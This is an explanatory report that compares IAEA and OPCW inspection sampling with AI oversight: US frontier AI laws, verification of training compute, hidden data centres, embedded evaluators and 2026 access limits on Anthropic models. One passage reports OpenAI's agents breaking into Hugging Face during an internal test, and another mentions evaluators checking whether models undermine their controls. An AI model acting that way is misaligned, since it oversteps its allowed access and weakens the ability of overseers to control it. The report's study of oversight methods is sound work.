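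Differences in how much the containers hold matter more, because the rule assumes that each one holds the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts differ and the operator empties as few containers as possible. If ten of the containers held 7.5 kg each, the operator could get 75 kg by emptying those ten, and checking 143 containers at random would have only about a 79 per cent chance of finding an emptied one.

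The operator could also obtain the same 75 kg by removing half a kilogram from each of 150 containers. Inspectors would then need to check only 16 containers for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of these, but a quick test for the presence of uranium would not reveal that a tenth of the uranium was missing. The IAEA therefore divides its sample between fast, rough tests and slower, precise ones.

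Choosing how high the chance of detection should be is a political judgement as much as a technical one. A 50 per cent chance of getting caught may deter a government that fears sanctions or an attack, but it may not deter one that expects to finish a bomb before anyone responds.

### The limit of plutonium accounting

Inspectors can count containers and fuel assemblies. At a reprocessing plant, however, operators dissolve spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, and inspectors have to rely on measurements of liquids and powders. They check the plant's books with a simple balance:

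material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At a site that handles only countable items, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero. At a reprocessing plant it almost never is, because every measurement is slightly wrong and some plutonium sticks to the pipes. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent (one standard deviation) at such plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. One per cent of that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

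Inspectors usually treat a shortfall as significant only if it exceeds two or three standard deviations, which here means 160 or 240 kg. With the 160 kg threshold, they would get an alarm in about 2.3 per cent of years in which nothing was missing. If the operator took 8 kg, enough for one bomb, the chance of an alarm would rise only to about 2.9 per cent, so an annual balance is almost useless for detecting a diversion of that size.

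Balancing the material accounts more often helps up to a point. In one month the plant would process about 670 kg, and a 1 per cent error on that is less than one significant quantity. But a scale that always reads slightly high produces the same error every month, so the errors add up over the year.

The much smaller plant at Tokai, Japan, shows how confusing this can be even without a diversion. In 2003 the Japanese government reported that about 206 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for after 25 years of operation. It later explained all but 59 kg, partly by finding that earlier calculations had overestimated the plutonium in the spent fuel.

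For these reasons the IAEA also uses seals, cameras and instruments that run continuously without an inspector. They are meant to detect someone removing plutonium, so that inspectors don't have to infer it from a small shortfall months later. But the IAEA then depends on the equipment working and on the state letting inspectors return to read it.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq and found in North Korea

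Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards. In the 1980s, inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year to check the fuel for its research reactors, and found it all there. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium with large electromagnets. Some of the work was done at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited.

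Checking more of Iraq's declared fuel would not have revealed the magnets. The old system tied inspection effort to the amount of material a state declared. Inspectors therefore spent most of their time on Canada, West Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries, and little on Iraq, which had little declared material.

Iraq also tried to exploit the timing of inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make a bomb before anyone could stop it, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

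The IAEA did better in North Korea the following year. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant and took samples of the plutonium and the waste. Plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into the element americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. About 4.7 per cent of the plutonium-241 turns into americium in the first year, and 9.2 per cent in two years.

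The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The composition of the waste also didn't match the declared plutonium. Inspectors could tell from the samples that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. It might have been grams or enough for a bomb.

To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared waste. American satellite photographs had helped to identify them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal that June, but expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Good investigative work had given other governments an early warning, but they still had to decide how to respond.

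### The Additional Protocol and the State-level concept

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to help inspectors find undeclared nuclear work. A state that accepts it has to report much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit more locations and take environmental samples there, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working.

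The protocol is voluntary, and the states with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse it. It is in force in 136 states, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements, according to an IAEA text published by the American Nuclear Society.

The IAEA then began dividing its effort according to what it calls the State-level concept. It looks at a country's whole nuclear programme and identifies the routes by which the country could obtain one significant quantity in metal form. One route might be to divert declared spent fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant, and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. Analysts estimate how long each step would take and where inspectors could detect it. A country with no reprocessing plant needs less checking of its spent fuel than one that could extract the plutonium within a month.

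If a country has an Additional Protocol and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared work, the IAEA can conclude that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It can then inspect the declared material less often. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a project of Hiroshima prefecture, 69 countries without nuclear weapons had this lighter arrangement at the end of 2021.

Russia and several other countries objected strongly to the concept in the early 2010s. They argued that IAEA officials could inspect some states more heavily than others for political reasons, perhaps using intelligence from those states' rivals. The IAEA replied that it uses the same method for every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and relies on objective factors, such as the state's nuclear facilities and technical skills. It also does not judge whether a government intends to build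 a bomb when it analyses the possible routes to one.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Whether a state has a reprocessing plant is a fact, but the factors also include matters of opinion, namely how well the state cooperates and what the IAEA's experience with it has been. Still, the alternative of continuing to spend most of the inspection effort on Canada and Japan was also unequal. The IAEA can probably best guard against bias by showing each state the reasons for that state's inspection plan.

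A much larger inequality comes from the agreements themselves. In India, Israel and Pakistan, the IAEA checks only particular facilities and materials. In the five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, the IAEA checks selected civilian facilities, and the government can withdraw material from safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes the IAEA's conclusions for these eight countries, and those conclusions cover only the items under safeguards. The IAEA could not extend them to a whole country by changing its methods.

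### Iran after inspectors lost access

Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iran's nuclear facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). On 12 June 2025, its board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, mainly because Iran had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

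The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the board in June, estimates that on the day the attacks began Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this uranium.

Inspectors don't know where this uranium is now. In February 2026 the IAEA saw vehicles regularly arriving at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of it, but the commercial satellite pictures it was using couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. After further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February, inspectors got into only one site, the Bushehr power station, in early June.

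The IAEA has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge. As long as a seal is intact or a camera has been running, inspectors can rely on their last measurement. Once the record has a gap, they have to measure everything again, and bombing makes even that inconclusive. If they eventually found 380 kg of the uranium, 61 kg would still be missing. Some of it might be under rubble, but the 61 kg would contain up to about 37 kg of uranium-235, which is more than one significant quantity.

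Other gaps are older. Iran ended access to its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so the IAEA doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran had built by the time of the attacks. That month Iran also stopped applying its Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified. The IAEA doesn't know the exact location of Iran's newest declared enrichment plant either.

Iran argues that normal inspections are legally and practically impossible while it is under threat of attack, and accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' findings as cover for military action. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replies that a state can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and has repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities. Iran's fear is understandable given the timing of the first attack, but a country that wanted to hide a bomb programme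 could make the same argument.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China, which voted against the resolution, have vetoes. In November Grossi reported that the IAEA still could not rule out a diversion. By then, verification of Iran's highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA aims to carry out monthly, was about sixteen months overdue.

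### Small stocks, chemical plants and budgets

Countries with very little nuclear material get much lighter treatment. Since the 1970s many have had a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual reports and inspections. The original version gave the IAEA little means of checking that a country still qualified. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided to offer only a stricter version, under which a country must report its nuclear material and inspectors may visit. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that the stricter version was in force for 69 countries by September 2021.

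Saudi Arabia shows why the old version was a problem. The country kept its protocol while it built a research reactor and talked of enriching uranium, and gave up the protocol only at the end of 2024. An exemption for small programmes needs a way to detect when a programme has outgrown it.

The chemical inspectorate, the OPCW, has the opposite problem, because thousands of ordinary factories could make something dangerous. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by danger and commercial use. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no civilian use, and inspectors often visit the few sites that make them. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and inspectors visit riskier plants more often. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene, once a battlefield gas, which industry uses in large quantities to make plastics.

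A fourth group consists of plants that make other organic chemicals, and a plant may belong to it without handling any listed chemical. Many of these could switch products quickly. The OPCW picks plants from this group and Schedule 3 partly at random, giving weight to what it knows about each plant and to a fair spread between countries. The treaty limits how many of them it can inspect in one country each year:

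maximum inspections = 3 + 5% of declared plant sites, or 20 if that is lower

A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive up to eight inspections a year. One with 340 can receive up to 20, and so can one with 1,000, where the average site would be inspected only once in fifty years. The cap limits the burden on large industries, but it also lets a country make inspection of any one plant less likely by having more plants.

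Before the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industrial inspections a year, 169 of them at plants in the fourth group. There were more than 4,000 such plants worldwide, so about one in 25 could expect an inspection in a given year. Inspecting so few plants would be a poor way to find a particular hidden weapon, but no operator could rule out an inspection.

Both agencies do this work cheaply. In the early 2020s the IAEA spent roughly €150 million a year on safeguards from its regular budget, and the OPCW's entire budget was a little over €70 million. The IAEA had more than 200,000 significant quantities under safeguards, each roughly enough material for one bomb and most of them in spent fuel, so it spent less than €750 a year on each. The IAEA itself says that funding has not kept pace with demand. Grading inspection effort by risk is partly a response to this shortfall, but governments could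 mistake it for a reason to keep the budget low.

### Which AI developers have which duties

American state laws on frontier AI divide developers into two grades. The first covers any developer that uses more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. The second covers those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. The EU's additional duties for models with "systemic risk" have no revenue condition.

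| | Extra duties for large revenue | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Annual outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | None | "Without undue delay" | No |
| California | Publish and follow a safety framework | 15 days | No |
| New York (from 2027) | Publish and follow a safety framework | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois (mostly from 2028) | Safety framework and audit | 72 hours | Yes |

Illinois's governor signed the state's frontier AI law on 6 July 2026. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk and the duty to file basic company information start in January 2027, and the other main duties start a year later, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Developers have 24 hours to report an incident that creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

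The audits are new in American law. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that an independent auditor will check each large developer's compliance every year, and that the developer must publish a redacted summary. The developer's safety framework must cover protection of the weights, the risks of using a model inside the company, and the risks to customers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

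TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without a national standard, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* (2026). Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, answered that specialist firms and large accounting companies could already do the work. He may be right, but his answer does not address the missing standard. The IAEA applies the same 8 kg threshold to every state, whereas each AI developer writes its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. An auditor can check whether a developer keeps its commitments, but a developer that commits to little will pass more easily.

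### Danger or size

Computation roughly indicates what a model can do, so a FLOP limit has some connection with danger, while a revenue limit has much less. A company may have less than $500 million in revenue because it has just trained a very capable model and hasn't begun to sell it, or because it releases its weights for free, even though published weights can't be recalled. Illinois wouldn't require an audit in either case.

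The usual argument for a revenue limit, that small companies can't afford the paperwork, is a good reason to spare a company that adapts someone else's model but a weak reason to spare one that trains its own at this scale. At Belfield's estimate of what GPT-4 cost per operation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $200 million. Newer chips have made computation cheaper, but a company that can fund such a run can probably also afford an auditor.

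Revenue gives some indication of how many people use a model, and therefore how far a fault could spread. But the number of honest customers matters very little to the risk that someone will steal the weights or use the model to help make a biological weapon.

European law comes closer to grading models by danger. When the Commission decides whether a model below the compute limit poses systemic risk, it considers the model's abilities and its reach, such as whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU use it. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation rules unless the model poses systemic risk.

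California's law covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Like a significant quantity of nuclear material, this sets a threshold for concern. But an inspector can weigh 8 kg of plutonium before anyone builds a bomb, while nobody can yet measure how many deaths a model might contribute to.

Until someone can, lawmakers could borrow some of the inspectorates' other methods. They could drop the revenue condition for audits of model security, where the danger doesn't depend on sales. They could schedule checks according to how quickly harm could follow, since a developer may release several models between one annual audit and the next. And when regulators test models below the compute limit, they could pick some at random, as the OPCW does with ordinary chemical plants.

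Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Examining 200 models equally closely would either cost a great deal or leave little time for the most dangerous ones.

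## Verifying claims about AI training

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on frontier AI developers to report how much computation they used, and that none of them has an independent technical way to check these figures. A government can question staff or seize records at home but not in a rival country, so an international limit on AI training would need something closer to nuclear inspections.

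Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the scheme that much of the later research builds on. (Chinchilla is a language model DeepMind announced in 2022.) Parts of the scheme use ordinary inspection methods, but the parts that would show what a chip computed are still research problems.

### What inspectors need and what developers hide

An inspector would have to confirm where a developer's chips are, how large a training run was, what data went into it and which tests the developer ran on the model. The best evidence would be the weights, the data and the details of the algorithms, which the developer would want to keep secret. An inspector who could copy all of these could check almost everything, but would also have a copy of the model.

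Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the problem into four claims:

- The developer really did the training it declared.
- That training followed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work in secret.
- There are no secret data centres.

A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so the scheme is roughly as good as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of spotting a false training record but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a government that wanted to cheat would build the hidden data centre.

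Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. This excludes personal computers, but it also limits which rules anyone can verify. Inspectors might confirm that 90 per cent of a model's training data followed a rule but be unable to confirm that all of it did, because a small amount of computation would be enough to break the rule.

### Following a declared run

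If a developer declared that it had trained a model on 20,000 chips at one site, inspectors under a scheme like Shavit's would check the claim in five steps.

| Step | What it confirms | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip | Proposed |
| Site check | The chips are where the owner says | In use at nuclear and chemical plants; proposed for AI |
| Fingerprints of the weights | Which training run a chip worked on | Proposed |
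| Re-running segments | The training record is true | Demonstrated in research, but not secure |
| Tests on trusted computers | The model and data meet the rules | Tried in a pilot, on a small scale |

The register would begin at the chip factories, where monitors could count new chips and record the first buyer of each one. Owners would then report any chip they resold or scrapped. Baker and colleagues consider this information less sensitive than a record of what the chips did. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

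For a site check, the inspector picks serial numbers at random from the register and asks to see those chips. They check the number burned into each chip against the register and look for physical signs of tampering. A developer that didn't want inspectors in its data centre could remove any storage that held secrets and send the chips to a neutral site. Ansari considers physical inspection ready to use, although it takes a lot of labour and shows only what is there on the day.

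The inspector also needs to know what the chips have been doing. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. Shavit proposes that the chip's built-in software save a copy of that part at random moments, on average once every ten days, and calculate a hash of it, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. The same data always produces the same hash, but nobody can work out the data from the hash. The inspector can therefore receive the hash while the developer keeps the weights private.

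The fingerprint is useful only if the inspector can connect it to a particular run. The developer therefore keeps a training record containing the data in the order it was used, the settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The developer gives the inspector hashes of this record so that it can't later substitute a different one.

Repeating the whole run to check the record would cost as much as the original. The inspector instead chooses pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats only the training between them. If the recorded weights at the end of a segment are W and the repeat produces W′, the segment passes when

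distance between W and W′ < ε

The tolerance ε has to be above zero because small hardware differences prevent even an honest repeat from matching exactly. If it is too small, honest developers will fail, and if it is too large, a false record might pass.

Hengrui Jia and colleagues created this method in 2021 so that developers could prove a model was their own work. Other researchers have since made false records that passed the original test. Shavit's version has to withstand a more capable cheater, who has the true record and might spend more on a false one than on the training. He left a secure version as an open problem, and in 2026 Ansari still rated the method as needing research.

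The developer would load its record onto a small group of computers that both sides had examined and that had no outside connection. The computers would compare the record with the hashes, repeat the chosen segments of the training run and run any tests the rules required. They would report only a yes or a no, like the information barriers scientists designed for warheads. As with those barriers, each side would worry about who had built the computers.

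Baker and colleagues report a small trial of the last step, in which Britain's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The trial used confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. Ansari adds that the versions available for AI chips did not yet support work spread over many chips, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands.

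### How many checks are enough

Inspectors can use the nuclear sampling rule to decide how many chips to check. The table assumes that a developer has declared 100,000 chips and that inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The last column assumes that the chips are Nvidia H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed of about 10^15 operations per second.

| Chips missing | Random checks needed | What the missing chips could compute in a year |
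|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 30 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | about 300 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | about 2,950 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

About 30 checks would probably detect the loss of enough chips to exceed the American state limits within a year, and about 300 would do the same for the EU limit. A group with 100 missing chips would need about eight years to reach the EU limit, so inspectors might reasonably decide not to look for losses that small.

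They can sample training segments in the same way. If 1 per cent of the recorded segments are false, the chance that 300 random re-runs include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the developer divided the run into 10,000 equal segments, re-running 300 would take about 3 per cent of the original computation. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1 per cent increase in cost much more readily than a 20 per cent increase.

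These calculations assume that the owner can't predict or influence the inspectors' choices, that each chip is the one its serial number indicates, and that every check gives the right answer. If re-running a false segment exposes it only half the time, the chance of catching the developer with 300 re-runs falls to about 78 per cent, and inspectors need about 600 to get back to 95 per cent.

The share of false segments matters even more. If 0.01 per cent of the segments were false, 300 random re-runs would miss all of them about 97 per cent of the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, that share of the training data would be more than 1.5 billion tokens. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a developer that lies about the size of a run, but it would probably miss a small amount of hidden dangerous data.

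Shavit calculates how many random checks it would take to detect a forbidden run when the chips used for it are present for inspection. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP spread over a year would occupy about 4,030 H100s at full speed, or 4 per cent of a stock of 100,000. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those chips would save at least one in a given month. Checking a random chip therefore has a 3.8 per cent chance of finding evidence of the run, and about 60 checks over the year give a 90 per cent chance of catching it.

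He also estimated the inspections needed to monitor AI training worldwide. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a run of 10^25 FLOP. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. This is encouraging, but the estimate leaves out the people who would monitor chip factories, run the trusted computers and investigate suspicious results. It also assumes that the inspectors know about all 10 million chips.

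### Building the checks into the hardware

Shavit's fingerprints depend on software inside a chip that the developer owns and could tamper with. Researchers have proposed a stronger design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which puts the AI chip and a second processor in a sealed case. The second processor monitors the instructions and data that go in and out, and can produce signed statements about what the chip did or prevent the chip from breaking a rule. If anyone opens the case, the device erases its secrets and can disable itself permanently.

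China and the United States would each be unlikely to trust such a device if the other had designed it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival countries could design one together and justify every choice to each other. If they can't cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own monitoring processor, and the device would lock whenever their outputs differed. A hidden weakness in one processor would then be of little use without a matching weakness in the other. The duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent.

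Inspectors would still have to check that factories had followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in 1,000 thoroughly, including tests of the self-disabling mechanism and detailed images of some chips. If a factory had produced 1,000 compromised devices, this would catch at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. A large secret training run would require many compromised devices, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that getting a powerful model out of the system might require only one.

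FlexHEGs remain a proposal. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia made them for finding faults, and Ansari considers such counters the weakest option against a determined cheat. He cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. Until then, inspectors would have to deal with many chips that lack secure metering.

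*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes going beyond checking, with chips that stop automatically when a training run reaches a fixed limit. This would make verification easier, but whoever controls the limit could also shut down another country's computers, which Ansari expects many states to find unacceptable. An agreement could require several governments to approve any shutdown, but nobody has worked out how this would work in detail.

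Some checks could work with existing chips. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would record the traffic between chips, and meters that would compare the chips' power use with the work the developer had declared. Engineers still have to develop and test versions that both sides could trust. Baker and colleagues also propose whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These need little or no new technology, but nobody can say how well they would work against a small group of loyal people.

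### Computing that nobody declared

Checks on declared chips are useless against a data centre that inspectors don't know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes secret data centres as the hardest problem for an agreement to halt frontier development.

Very large data centres are difficult to hide. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can photograph the construction and the cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. Electricity companies already measure the supply. None of this shows what the computers are doing, though, and a data centre used for weather forecasting may look much the same. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

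Smaller projects stand out less. BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, which wouldn't be unusual for a large office building.

Cloud companies have better information about their own customers, because they already record chip use for billing. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from patterns in power, network and chip use, with 95 per cent accuracy. But if training runs are rare, most of the software's alarms can be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind of job correctly. It will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so more than four-fifths of its alarms will be false. No one has systematically tested the software on customers who were trying to disguise their work.

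Sales and customs records can also help find hidden computing. Analysts can already look for countries that suddenly import far more chips than their own data centres seem to need, a possible sign that someone is sending them on. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced guilty pleas by a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner in a smuggling case. The prosecutors said the scheme involved exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, partly with false paperwork. At $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips, enough to reach the EU's training limit within a few months.

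Timing a chip's replies could also help to verify its location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 1,500 kilometres each way. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Dallas is therefore not in China. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the method as feasible in the near term. The method would find a smuggled chip only if the chip had the software and someone followed up when it stopped replying.

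A developer might also avoid building one large, visible site by spreading a training run over many small ones. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Llama 3.1 405B is about forty times larger, so this doesn't yet show that a frontier run could work the same way, but the methods are improving quickly. If they came to work for frontier runs, satellite pictures would become less useful, but a chip register would still help.

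Even a good register would miss some important work. Scher cites a study of the algorithms behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations required no more computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could find every group of eight chips in the world. But researchers often need larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at full scale, and those would be easier to detect.

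Scher examines 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding secret projects. As a model, he suggests the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Relying on informants assumes that a secret project needs people who might talk. If AI systems can do most of the research, a project will need fewer staff, so there will be fewer potential informants.

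### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of the technology for verifying claims about AI training has not been built, but two companies have started to give outsiders access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month both companies also agreed to outside auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord.

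Outside evaluators had usually tested models shortly before release. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an evaluation organisation, wanted to be an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing is sound.

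Anthropic has given METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, more access than other evaluators. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports and can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell readers if it disagrees with a cut. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, by contrast needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

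OpenAI announced its programme with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

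| | IAEA inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Safeguards agreement with the state | Company's invitation | Company's invitation, for four months |
| Access | Declared material and sites; more under the Additional Protocol | Close to that of an employee | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff |
| Reporting | To the IAEA's board, which can report a state to the Security Council | Publishes its own findings, with narrow cuts | Publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can limit the evidence |

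The evaluators have some advantages over the IAEA. METR can publish its findings directly, whereas the IAEA sends its detailed reports on individual countries to member governments. Evaluators can also ask researchers why they made a decision, which may reveal more than a measurement. IAEA inspectors also face restrictions, since a state can refuse to accept particular inspectors, as Iran did with several experienced ones in 2023.

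The main difference is that a state that shuts out IAEA inspectors breaks an agreement, and the board can report it, whereas the AI companies' programmes are voluntary. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, and Scher mentions the resident inspectors who have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But banks and power companies can't choose their inspectors or limit what those inspectors see.

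Financial ties are another problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the work of the first embedded evaluator it named, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's fees, but it still has a reason to keep a business partner happy. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

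OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that this work has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

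Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. He quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which warns readers but doesn't tell them what the employee said.

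Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Under the November terms, if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Someone who wanted to report a problem without OpenAI finding out would have to go elsewhere.

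## Government control of access to frontier AI models in 2026

Outside evaluators can work inside AI companies only if the companies invite them. At the start of 2026, the companies also decided for themselves who could use their most capable models. By the end of June, the US government had caused Anthropic to switch off two models, drawn up a list of organisations that could regain access to one of them, and asked OpenAI to postpone a public launch. Congress had passed no new law authorising these actions.

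### Access on the companies' terms

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The partners used it to scan their own code so they could repair flaws before attackers found them. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations, provided they met its security requirements.

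On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had heavy safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that appear to involve help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

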